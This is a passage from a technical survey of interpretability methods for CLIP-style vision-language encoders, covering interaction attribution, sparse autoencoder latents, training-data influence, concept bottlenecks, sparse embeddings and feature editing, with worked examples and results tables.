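FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, masks the original inputs and needs no gradients. It treats the patches and text tokens as players in a cooperative game, in which the payoff $\nu(M)$ is the similarity when only the set $M$ is visible. It then approximates this payoff with

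$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

where $e_i$ is the effect of one patch or token and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having two of them together. The pairs can be two patches, two tokens, or one of each. To find the numbers, FIxLIP draws random masks that keep each player with probability $p$, and minimises the squared error between $\nu$ and $\hat\nu$. The results are known in game theory as weighted Banzhaf interactions. A high $p$ keeps the masked inputs close to normal ones.

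Because the image and text encoders are separate, a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions give a million similarities with only 2,000 encoder passes. The number of pairs of patches and tokens is still a problem. With 196 image patches in a ViT-B/16 and 30 caption tokens, there are 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues usually keep only the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual effects, which leaves 2,556 pairs.

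One test combines four ImageNet pictures into one image and pairs it with text that names up to four of the objects. Attribution should be positive between a word and its own picture and negative elsewhere. The score is the share of the total attribution that has the correct sign, and a random explanation scores 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, a first-order heat map | 0.68 | 0.28 |
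| Shapley values, first-order | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With four objects, the first-order methods do little better than chance, as the example of the dog and the beach suggests. Moeller and colleagues' method ranks first, but it did much worse than FIxLIP when Baniecki and colleagues deleted and inserted patches and words in 1,000 COCO examples. They attribute the gap to the method leaving out the effects of individual patches and words, and of pairs within one modality.

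Each test favours the method whose design it matches. The four-picture test measures only links between words and regions, which is all that Moeller and colleagues compute, while the deletion test uses masked inputs like those to which FIxLIP was fitted. The best $p$ also depends on how much of the input is deleted, with 0.7 working better when less than half is deleted and 0.3 when more is. A score therefore has no single correct table of interactions. FIxLIP also became less faithful as the number of patches grew, and it leaves out effects that need three or more players.

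It can still expose a match made for a bad reason. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch of the photograph containing the printed word "dollar". *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same game to a biomedical model.

### Which internal features raise a score

A region may contribute to a score through its colour, its texture or a word printed on it, and a map of patches can't separate these. Dreyer and colleagues therefore attribute the score to the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the class token after the last block. They want to know how much the similarity $y$ would fall if latent $j$, with activation $a_j$, were switched off. A first-order estimate needs only one gradient:

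$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A common shortcut, known as the Logit Lens, takes the latent's dictionary direction $v_j$ and computes its cosine similarity with the text embedding $\tau$. This ignores how active the latent is in the image. It also ignores the step that scales the embedding to length one. Leaving out layer normalisation, with $x$ as the image vector before scaling and both $v_j$ and $\tau$ of length one, the derivative gives

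$$R_j\approx\frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\Big(v_j\cdot \tau-y\,\cos(v_j,x)\Big)$$

The Logit Lens keeps only $v_j\cdot \tau$. The subtracted term appears because a latent also makes the image vector longer, which shrinks every other latent's share of the final embedding.

Suppose the image vector has length 1 and a similarity of 0.30 with the text, and a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.15 with the text and 0.60 with the image. Under the Logit Lens, this latent supports the match. But the bracket is 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.60 = −0.03, so by the gradient estimate the latent lowers the score. If its activation is 0.1, switching it off raises the similarity to 0.302, as the estimate predicts. If its activation is 0.5, the estimate predicts a rise to 0.315, but the similarity actually falls to 0.279. The gradient describes small changes, so for a strongly active latent even the sign of the estimate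 can be wrong.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimate on 5,000 ImageNet images with a ViT-L/14. Switching off latents in the estimate's order lowered the score faster than following the Logit Lens, the Logit Lens multiplied by activation, or any of three other rankings. Switching them back on in the same order also restored the score fastest. The estimate therefore finds latents that affect the score, but the test doesn't check whether their labels are correct. Weakly active latents were mostly hard to interpret. Activation had a correlation of 0.75 with Clarity, so the important latents tended to be easier to interpret.

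To find unexpected dependencies, they recorded how much each latent usually contributes to a class's score on pictures of that class. They then looked for confident matches with pictures of something else in which a latent contributed far more than usual, and inspected these by hand. This turned up more than 220 failure cases of four types:

- words with two meanings, such as "crane"
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"
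- words printed in the picture
- things that merely tend to appear with the class

Compared with linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings, text prompts were less prone to errors from things that appear together, but more prone to errors from ambiguous class names and words printed in the image. Larger models did better. Putting the class name into a template such as "an image of" reduced errors from printed words more than errors from ambiguous names.

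The strongest check was on a linear classifier that Dreyer and colleagues trained to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin lesions. Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink tint in the background. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This confirmed that the latents responded to the tint and that the classifier relied on it. They didn't run such a check for each of the 220 cases.

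### Which training pairs taught the association

To find out which examples taught a model that a certain image and caption belong together, one could remove some examples, train again and see whether the similarity falls. Doing this for every example is impossible, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the result:

1. Describe how well the model matches a pair with the number $\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$, where $p_1$ is the softmax probability that the image picks its own caption and $p_2$ the probability that the caption picks its own image.
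2. Compute the gradient of this number with respect to all the model's weights. Near the end of training, the model behaves roughly like a linear model with these gradients as its inputs.
3. Compress each gradient to 20,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products.
4. Apply a known formula for how leaving out one example changes a logistic regression.
5. Average the results over 100 models, each trained on a random part of the data.

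For a single model that classifies, the formula for the influence of training example $i$ on target $z$ is

$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi$ is a compressed gradient, $\Phi$ holds those of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct answer for example $i$. An example has a large influence if learning it changes the weights in the same way as learning the target would. The inverse matrix discounts directions that many examples share, and the last factor discounts examples that the model already gets right. For CLIP, Park and colleagues treat matching as two classification problems, one in each direction.

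They tested this on small CLIP models trained on COCO. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, under 0.5% of the data, and trained ten new models. The target pair's similarity fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own embedding space lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the examples chosen by TracIn, an older gradient method, had no significant effect. (These are not raw cosines. The unit is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity in the data set.)

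The model may therefore learn an association from training examples that look quite different from the target. For a photograph of giraffes with a caption about "a couple of animals", the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, while TRAK's top examples shared the phrase and often showed other animals.

Retraining is the most direct of these faithfulness tests because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. But the experiment tested examples in groups of 400, so the score of any one example remains uncertain, and it doesn't show which part of an example mattered. Its training set also had only a little over 80,000 examples, compared with 400 million pairs for OpenAI's CLIP, and training 100 models at that scale to explain one is infeasible.

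The contrastive loss also makes it harder to trace a score to training examples, because each pair supplies wrong answers for the other pairs in its batch. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) adapts the classical influence formula to this loss. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes gradients with respect to the weight of each training example and uses them to select data for CLIP. This selection improves the model overall but doesn't explain a particular match.

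*InfCLIP* (Ki and Chung, 2026) reports the largest removal test so far, on the three million pairs of CC3M. Its score replaces the gradients with a formula that uses only a finished model's embeddings, and takes less than a minute to compute for the whole data set. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retraining lowered ImageNet accuracy from 16.4% to 9.2%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 15.0%. This shows that the highest-scoring pairs are useful for ImageNet as a whole.

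A second experiment comes closer to testing single associations. Ki and Chung chose 1,000 training pairs and found the most influential neighbours of each. Removing the neighbours lowered the similarity within the 1,000 pairs much more than removing the pairs themselves did. But each chosen pair can have several neighbours, and under the published definition a pair can count as its own neighbour, so the comparison may be uneven. Ki and Chung also report that high scores agree with TracIn's, which is weak support given how TracIn did in Park and colleagues' test.

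Most associations plausibly depend on many related examples. *Captured by Captions* (2025) measures how much a pair's similarity depends on whether that pair was in the training data. This dependence averaged 0.586 for 500 pairs with shuffled captions and 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs. No other examples support a wrong caption, so the model has to memorise it.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) connects all these kinds of explanation by tracing an output to training examples, then to sparse latents within each example, and then to the phrases and image regions that activate those latents. In a Gemma model that answers questions about pictures, switching off the 256 most influential latents changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active latents. However, the paper applies the method only to models that generate text, not to a dual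 encoder.

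## Specifying features in advance

The methods described so far take a trained model and name its features afterwards, which may leave some needed concepts without a latent and some latents without a clear name. The alternative is to choose the features first. A word list fixes their names, and a concept bottleneck makes class scores depend on named concepts. Sparse training gives the embedding mostly inactive coordinates that are easier to name, though the data still determine what each one represents.

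### Writing an embedding as a sum of words

SpLiCE, from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, expresses an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, without near-duplicates. Because of the modality gap, the method first mean-centres the image and word embeddings and rescales them to length one. It then solves

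$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

where $z$ is the image vector, the columns of $C$ are the word vectors and $w$ holds one weight per word. This is the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, except that the dictionary is fixed and the computer solves for the weights separately for each image. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) draws the same contrast with DN-CBM, a method that learns its dictionary.

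Suppose the beach photo's vector is (0.8, 0.6), $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the vocabulary has three words (all the numbers are invented):

| Word | Vector | Inner product with the image | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "beach" | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "puppy" | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 | 0 |

SpLiCE gives "puppy" no weight, even though "puppy" is as similar to the image as "beach" is, because "dog" already accounts for most of what "puppy" would add. "Dog" and "beach" leave a remainder of (0.2, 0.2), whose inner product with "puppy" is only 0.136, and a word enters the sum only if this inner product reaches $\lambda$. A ranking by similarity would list "puppy" alongside "beach".

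For a real image, the method typically keeps 5 to 20 words. For one COCO photograph, these included the text on a sign, and for another, the phrase "macro shot". Averaging the word weights over a class can reveal patterns in the data set. ImageNet's monarch butterfly class had a high weight on "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation pictures. The weights can also reveal associations in the model. The kimono class had a high weight on "doll", although every picture showed a real person.

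The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Their average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. A word and the same word with "not" in front still had a similarity of 0.61 after centring.

### What the word list costs

Bhalla and colleagues tested zero-shot classification with OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 image embeddings rebuilt from 20 to 35 words. Accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397 (scenes), from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 (objects), and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. With 512 words per image, accuracy on ImageNet matched the original 55.2%, but a list that long is no easier to read than the embedding's own 512 numbers.

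The loss was larger on ImageNet with short lists, because many of its classes are animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary helped considerably. SpLiCE is therefore less general than one might expect from its 15,000 terms, since a user with a specialised task has to know which words are missing.

The rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than ones built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE captures the meaning in CLIP's embeddings and leaves out "non-semantic" noise. But the missing part could also include visual details that captions seldom mention, or combinations of features that aren't simple sums. Their test of additivity points to the second possibility. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's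 embedding with the best weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The weights were close to one half each, as they had hoped, but the cosine similarity between the sum and the actual embedding was only about 0.76, which leaves 42% of the embedding's squared length unexplained.

The best evidence for the words is that removing them has the expected effect. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of faces, accuracy in detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy in classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. On Waterbirds, removing words such as "forest" and "bamboo" raised a linear classifier's accuracy on water birds in front of land from 48% to 60%.

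### Class scores from named concepts

SpLiCE describes an embedding but does not show which words determined a classification. A concept bottleneck model does, because it first scores the image on named concepts, such as "has feathers", and then computes the class scores from those scores alone. Early versions needed training images with concept labels and worked only for a fixed list of classes. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduces EZPC, which needs no concept labels and accepts new classes.

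EZPC learns one matrix $A$ with a column for each concept. With $v$ as the image embedding and $t_k$ as the text embedding of class $k$, both written as rows, it computes

$$c_x=vA,\qquad c_k=t_kA,\qquad \text{score}_k=\sum_j c_x^{(j)}\,c_k^{(j)}$$

A concept adds a lot to the score if both the picture and the class name score high on it. If a picture scores 0.5 on "feathers" and the class "blue jay" scores 0.6, the concept contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

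The columns of $A$ start as the text embeddings of phrases that GPT-3 wrote for the classes (4,751 phrases for ImageNet). Training then minimises two losses while CLIP stays frozen. The matching loss is the squared distance between $A$ and these starting values, and the reconstruction loss is the difference between EZPC's class probabilities and CLIP's.

Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 80% of the classes in each data set and tested with all the classes as possible answers. The accuracies below use CLIP's ResNet-50 and are harmonic means of the accuracies on trained and new classes. The last column shows how often EZPC and CLIP chose the same class.

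| Data set | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE | EZPC agrees with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 27.0% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 69.3% | 68.2% | 38.9% | 92.9% |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 7.0% | 84.0% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% | 72.4% |

SpLiCE does far worse here than in its original tests. It was run with default settings and a general vocabulary poorly suited to 200 bird species. EZPC is close to CLIP's accuracy everywhere except on the full ImageNet, and takes hardly any longer to run. But the paper presents EZPC as an explanation of CLIP's predictions, and for more than a quarter of ImageNet pictures, EZPC explains a different prediction from the one CLIP made.

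The explanations mix relevant and irrelevant concepts. For pictures of the sea, the top concepts included "a beach" and "reefs", but also "a hammock", which was not shown. For cardinals, they included "a red crest on the head" and "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs).

To test whether the listed concepts matter, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten largest contributions from the predicted class's score. This changed 16.9% of predictions, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. Because the score is a sum, removing its largest terms is bound to lower it more than removing random ones, so the test does not show that the concepts' names are right. The other 83% of predictions stayed the same without any of the ten concepts a user would see. On average, 490 concepts contributed more than 0.01 to the score.

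### Information that leaks through the names

A common objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name doesn't mention and the class scores depend on that information. A "feathers" score might encode the colour of the sky, which also helps identify birds.

EZPC's score equals $vAA^{\top}t_k^{\top}$, so it matches CLIP's similarity exactly if $AA^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. The ResNet-50's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, and infinitely many matrices with 4,751 columns meet this condition. One could fill such a matrix with random numbers, make its rows perpendicular and of length one, and label the columns "feathers", "metal" and so on. The resulting bottleneck would have CLIP's full accuracy, but its explanations would be meaningless, because only the matching loss ties the columns to their names.

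The ablation on ImageNet-100 shows that the two losses conflict. With only the reconstruction loss, accuracy was 69.3%, the same as CLIP's. Adding the matching loss lowered it to 68.2%. With only the matching loss, accuracy was near chance, because $A$ stays at its starting values. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave the reconstruction loss 100 times as much weight, accuracy rose to 69.2%, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top ten.

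After normal training, the columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the text embeddings they started from. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts kept their meaning. But the text embeddings of different concepts had an average similarity of 0.69 with each other, so 0.65 is weak evidence that a column still represents its own phrase. A better test would check whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to the other phrases.

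### Random words in place of descriptions

A related objection is that descriptions can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to their meaning. An earlier method, DCLIP, had GPT-3 write several descriptions of each class, put them in prompts such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged the similarities. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random strings of characters. They call the result WaffleCLIP. These are average accuracies on eight data sets with a ViT-B/32:

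| Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "A photo of a {class}." | 57.34% |
| GPT-3 descriptions of each class | 58.56% |
| The same random GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The plain prompt with a general category added | 58.96% |
| Random words with a general category | 59.47% |
| Random words and GPT-3 descriptions with a general category | 60.21% |

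Random words did as well as the descriptions, so most of the gain came from averaging over several prompts. Accuracy fell when Roth and colleagues scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. The descriptions were ahead by only 0.2 points with the larger ViT-L/14 and by 0.6 with a ResNet-50.

Meaning did help when it resolved an ambiguity. The general category, in a phrase such as "a photo of a food", specifies what kind of thing the class is, so that "boxer" in a set of dog breeds means the dog and not the athlete. The last two rows also suggest that the descriptions contribute something beyond random words. Roth and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the descriptions adding a different kind of noise to the average, not to their meaning.

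Random words can work in these prompts because every prompt still contains the class name. EZPC also relies on the class name, computing each class's concept scores from the name's embedding. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Training EZPC with random phrases in place of concepts would test this directly.

SpLiCE passes a version of this test, since its word list clearly beat an equally large dictionary of random vectors in zero-shot classification. The difference is due to sparsity. A sum of 20 vectors can represent an image well only if the dictionary contains suitable directions, whereas thousands of concept scores can preserve an embedding whatever their directions. Similarly, TextSpan's candidate texts mattered most when each attention head got only a few of them.

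### Adding missing concepts to a sparse autoencoder

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) combine a learned dictionary with one chosen in advance. They first examined an ordinary SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on ImageNet activations from a late layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. They labelled the latents with CLIP-Dissect, which compares each latent's activations across many images with the CLIP similarities between those images and a set of phrases, then assigns the latent the phrase that matches best. They used the strength of this match as the latent's interpretability score.

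The steerability score measures whether a latent can change another model's output. The researchers set the latent to a high value while LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's image vectors, described a blank white image in one word. The score is the similarity between that word and the latent's label.

Only 18.8% of latents were above average on both label match and steerability, and 36.3% were below average on both. These shares depend on using the average as the cut-off, so they don't mean that 19% of latents are good in absolute terms. A clear label doesn't guarantee control, since 19.9% of latents had an above-average label match but below-average steerability.

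The SAE also lacked many concepts. Its latents' labels covered 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, a collection of visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two larger lists of ImageNet concepts, and 28.0% of the 20,000 most common English words. This method probably understates coverage, because each latent gets only one label, so a latent labeled "sofa" would leave "couch" uncovered.

The concept-bottleneck SAE removes the latents with the lowest combined scores, keeps 30,000, and adds new latents for the concepts on the user's list that the SAE lacks. The old latents stay frozen while three losses train the new ones:

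- The reconstruction loss makes the old and new latents together reproduce the original activation.
- The interpretability loss makes each new latent's scores follow CLIP's zero-shot scores for the concept's name.
- The steerability loss feeds the reconstructed activation back into the concept encoder and again compares the result with CLIP's scores, so that the decoder writes each concept in a form the encoder can read.

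Across the whole dictionary, the interpretability score rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and steerability on the white image from 0.203 to 0.250. The results by type of latent show where this came from:

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|
| All latents of the original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Removed | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Newly added concepts | 0.323 | 0.219 |
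| Whole new dictionary | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from deleting low-scoring latents, which raises the average without improving any latent. The new latents have the clearest labels, but their training target and the interpretability score both rely on similarity to the concept's name, as measured by CLIP. The new latents also steer the output less well than the latents that were kept.

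The additions give the SAE latents for concepts it lacked. The result isn't a strict bottleneck, because the reconstruction also passes through 30,000 latents that nobody specified, and information about a named concept can reach the output through those instead. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on CLIP-Dissect giving accurate labels.

### Why non-negative embeddings have readable coordinates

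The coordinates of an ordinary CLIP embedding have no fixed meaning because the loss depends only on inner products. Rotating all image and text embeddings together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the loss stays the same. The loss therefore doesn't favor aligning a concept with one coordinate. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this freedom to rotate by forbidding negative numbers in the embedding.

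If two images have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The non-negativity rule excludes this rotation because it produces a negative entry. The only change that keeps both vectors non-negative and all inner products the same is swapping the coordinates.

Requiring embeddings to be non-negative also makes them sparse. An unrelated image and caption should have a similarity near zero. Ordinary embeddings can get there because positive and negative terms cancel, as in (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Non-negative embeddings have no negative terms to cancel the positive ones, so their similarity is zero only if no coordinate is nonzero in both.

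The theory uses a simplified contrastive loss, which for images $x_i$ and captions $y_j$ is

$$-2\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)\,x_i\cdot y_j+\sum_{i,j}p(i)\,p(j)\,(x_i\cdot y_j)^2$$

Here $p(i,j)$ is the probability that image $i$ and caption $j$ occur as a pair, and $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are their separate probabilities. Apart from a constant, this is the same as

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{p(i,j)}{\sqrt{p(i)\,p(j)}}-\sqrt{p(i)\,p(j)}\;x_i\cdot y_j\right)^2$$

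as one can check by multiplying out the square. Minimising the loss thus means approximating a large table of co-occurrences by the product of two smaller tables, one with the image embeddings and one with the text embeddings. Co-occurrences are never negative. If the embeddings can't be negative either, the problem becomes non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method known for splitting data into recognisable parts, such as the parts of a face.

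Wang and colleagues prove the equivalence for pairs of altered copies of one image, and Qin and colleagues note that it extends to image-text pairs. Under further assumptions, the best embedding has one coordinate for each hidden class, and its value increases with the probability of that class given the input. The solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the coordinates, if every class has at least one example that belongs to no other class. This guarantee is stronger than the one Daunhawer and colleagues proved for ordinary contrastive learning, where the shared content is recovered only as a block. But it requires as many coordinates as hidden classes, and nobody knows that number for web data.

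In image-only experiments, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for a typical picture, and the images that activated a coordinate belonged to the same class more often than with ordinary training. One drawback was that some coordinates, 86 of 512 in one case, were never active.

### Sparse CLIP

Sparse CLIP, from January 2026, applies this idea to image-text training. Qin and colleagues added a ReLU after the final linear map of a ViT-L/14 and expanded its output from 768 to 55,296 dimensions. They trained the model from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs with the usual CLIP loss.

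Small trial runs showed that the ReLU and the extra dimensions are both necessary. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and the extra dimensions helped only with the ReLU. Forcing sparsity with an L1 penalty or a TopK rule gave much worse accuracy, probably because these methods cut the number of active coordinates from the start, while the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

A lower ceiling on the logit scale made the embeddings sparser. Qin and colleagues have no full explanation for this. One possible reason is that a low scale requires larger differences in similarity for the same confidence. Non-negative embeddings can't have similarities below zero, so the model has to bring those of wrong pairs closer to zero, which leaves fewer coordinates active in both. The two full-size models differ in this ceiling, which was 50 for Sparse and 40 for Sparse+:

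| | Dense baseline | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active coordinates | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six zero-shot tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| COCO, right image ranked first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| COCO, a right caption ranked first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

An embedding in the Sparse model has about 365 active coordinates. The model's higher average accuracy depends on two of the six tests. It gained 4.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, and 1.3 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions, but lost accuracy on ImageNet and two of its variants. The larger output also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so sparsity may not have caused the gains.

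Retrieval got worse, especially in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that a sparse embedding mostly represents the main subject of a picture, whereas COCO captions usually mention several things. This drawback matters because retrieval is the task in which contrastive encoders have their clearest lead.

Sparse CLIP scored better than the SAEs on every measure. On ImageNet, its two versions had a Clarity of 0.549 and 0.559, compared with about 0.52 for the two released SAEs and 0.485 for arbitrary pairs of images. In the two versions, 88% and 86% of coordinates were active for at least some images, about twice the share in the SAEs. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the SAEs were trained on other CLIP models. Using an SAE trained on the dense baseline would make the comparison fairer.

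Sparse CLIP's stronger advantage is that images and text share its features. Qin and colleagues used the same modality score as Papadimitriou and colleagues, who had found that most SAE latents respond to only one modality. In Sparse+, most coordinates responded to both, and already did so after 1% of training. The loss helps explain why. If only images activate a coordinate, its product with the matching text coordinate is always zero, so it adds nothing to the similarity between any image and caption. But it still takes up part of the image embedding's fixed length, which lowers the image's similarity to the right caption.

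A coordinate active for both modalities could still represent different things in each. To check this, Qin and colleagues compared each coordinate's top images with its top words from a list of 98,619. They report that the images and words matched for most coordinates. One coordinate's top images showed British money, buildings and food, while its top words were mostly names of cities. Another's top word was "conjunctivitis", but some of its top images showed eye make-up.

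The meanings of these features changed during training. One coordinate responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Sparse CLIP makes features easier to name but doesn't let a user choose them in advance.

### Restricting which features fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning can change a model so much that earlier findings about its features no longer hold. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the image embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet. Only 19% of the latents that were active before fine-tuning were still active for the same images afterwards, and the SAE reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than a vector of zeros would have.

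Their method, SAE-FT, keeps the SAE frozen and adds two penalties to the fine-tuning loss. For each image, let $\Delta r$ be the change in the embedding since before fine-tuning, $\Delta s$ the change in its SAE code and $W_{\text{dec}}$ the decoder. The first penalty is

$$\lVert\Delta r-W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\rVert^2$$

which is small if the dictionary can account for the change. The second penalises the activation of any latent that was inactive for that image in the original model. Latents that were already active can become stronger or weaker without a penalty. The SAE is a TopK SAE with a fixed number of active latents, so a new one can only appear by replacing an old one.

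In one example, the original model classified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner latent was more active than its pirate-ship latent. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship latent was more active and the model classified the ship correctly, but the schooner latent was still active. Lim and colleagues found a similar reuse of existing features in MaPLe.

Morelli and colleagues measured robustness as the average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renderings. An L2 penalty, the simplest alternative in the table, penalises the squared length of $\Delta r$. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

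| Method | ImageNet | Average on altered versions | Original latents still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

SAE-FT produces much more robust models than ordinary fine-tuning, but so does the L2 penalty, which needs no SAE. The 0.1-point difference between them is no larger than the variation between runs, and Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal. Keeping more of the original latents made the changes easier to follow but did not make the model noticeably more robust than the L2 penalty did.

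The dictionary may help more when the original model is weak at a task and has to change a lot. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the original model scored 11.0 out of 100 on pictures from new locations. SAE-FT raised this to 38.1 and the L2 penalty to 34.7, although SAE-FT's result varied by 1.6 points between runs. On satellite images, both methods had 42.8% accuracy in the worst-performing region.

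## Removing or strengthening features in a trained model

Researchers can also edit a model after training by removing or strengthening a feature each time it processes an image. They make the change in the final embedding, in the output of chosen attention heads, or in the latent code of a sparse autoencoder. Sensitivity to written words is the best-studied case because anyone can test it by writing a word on a photograph.

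### Three operations

The simplest operation projects a direction out of the embedding. If the unit vector $u$ represents the unwanted feature, one subtracts the embedding's component along it:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that an embedding has only two numbers. The first is positive for water birds and negative for land birds, and the second is positive for water in the background and negative for land. A photo of a land bird in front of a lake has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). The prompt "a water bird" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and "a land bird" has (−0.6, −0.8), because pictures of water birds usually show water. The photo's similarities to the two prompts are 0.28 and −0.28, so the model wrongly classifies it as a water bird. The background direction is (0, 1), and the photo's component along it is 0.8. Subtracting that component from the photo's embedding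 leaves (−0.6, 0). The similarities become −0.36 and 0.36, so the model classifies the photo as a land bird.

Projecting the prompts instead of the photo gives the same similarities, because

$$\big(x-(x\cdot u)u\big)\cdot y=x\cdot y-(x\cdot u)(u\cdot y)=x\cdot\big(y-(y\cdot u)u\big)$$

A photo service could therefore correct a few class prompt embeddings without changing its ten million stored image embeddings. Rescaling the corrected prompt embeddings to length one would break this equality, because each would be multiplied by a different factor.

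The result depends on how well $u$ isolates the feature. If $u$ were (0.28, 0.96), it would overlap slightly with the direction for water birds. For a water bird in front of water, at (0.6, 0.8), removing $u$ would then reduce the similarity to the correct prompt to 0.12, compared with 0.36 if $u$ were the exact background direction. Removing a direction taken from text can also leave much of the feature in the image embeddings. Lee and colleagues found that the image and text directions for the same object were about 61 degrees apart on average. At that angle, projecting out the text direction would leave 87% of the image direction's length. A classifier trained on the image embeddings could still detect the feature, even though text prompts no longer could.

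The second operation ablates attention heads. Let $c^{l,h}(I)$ be what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes directly to the embedding of image $I$, and $\bar c^{\,l,h}$ its average over many images. Ablating a set $S$ of heads gives

$$M'(I)=M(I)-\sum_{(l,h)\in S}\big(c^{l,h}(I)-\bar c^{\,l,h}\big)$$

This changes only the heads' direct contributions. Setting a head's output to zero while the model runs also changes the vectors that later layers receive.

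The third operation changes one latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If latent $j$ has activation $z_j$ and dictionary direction $D_j$, setting the activation to $s$ gives

$$x'=x+(s-z_j)\,D_j$$

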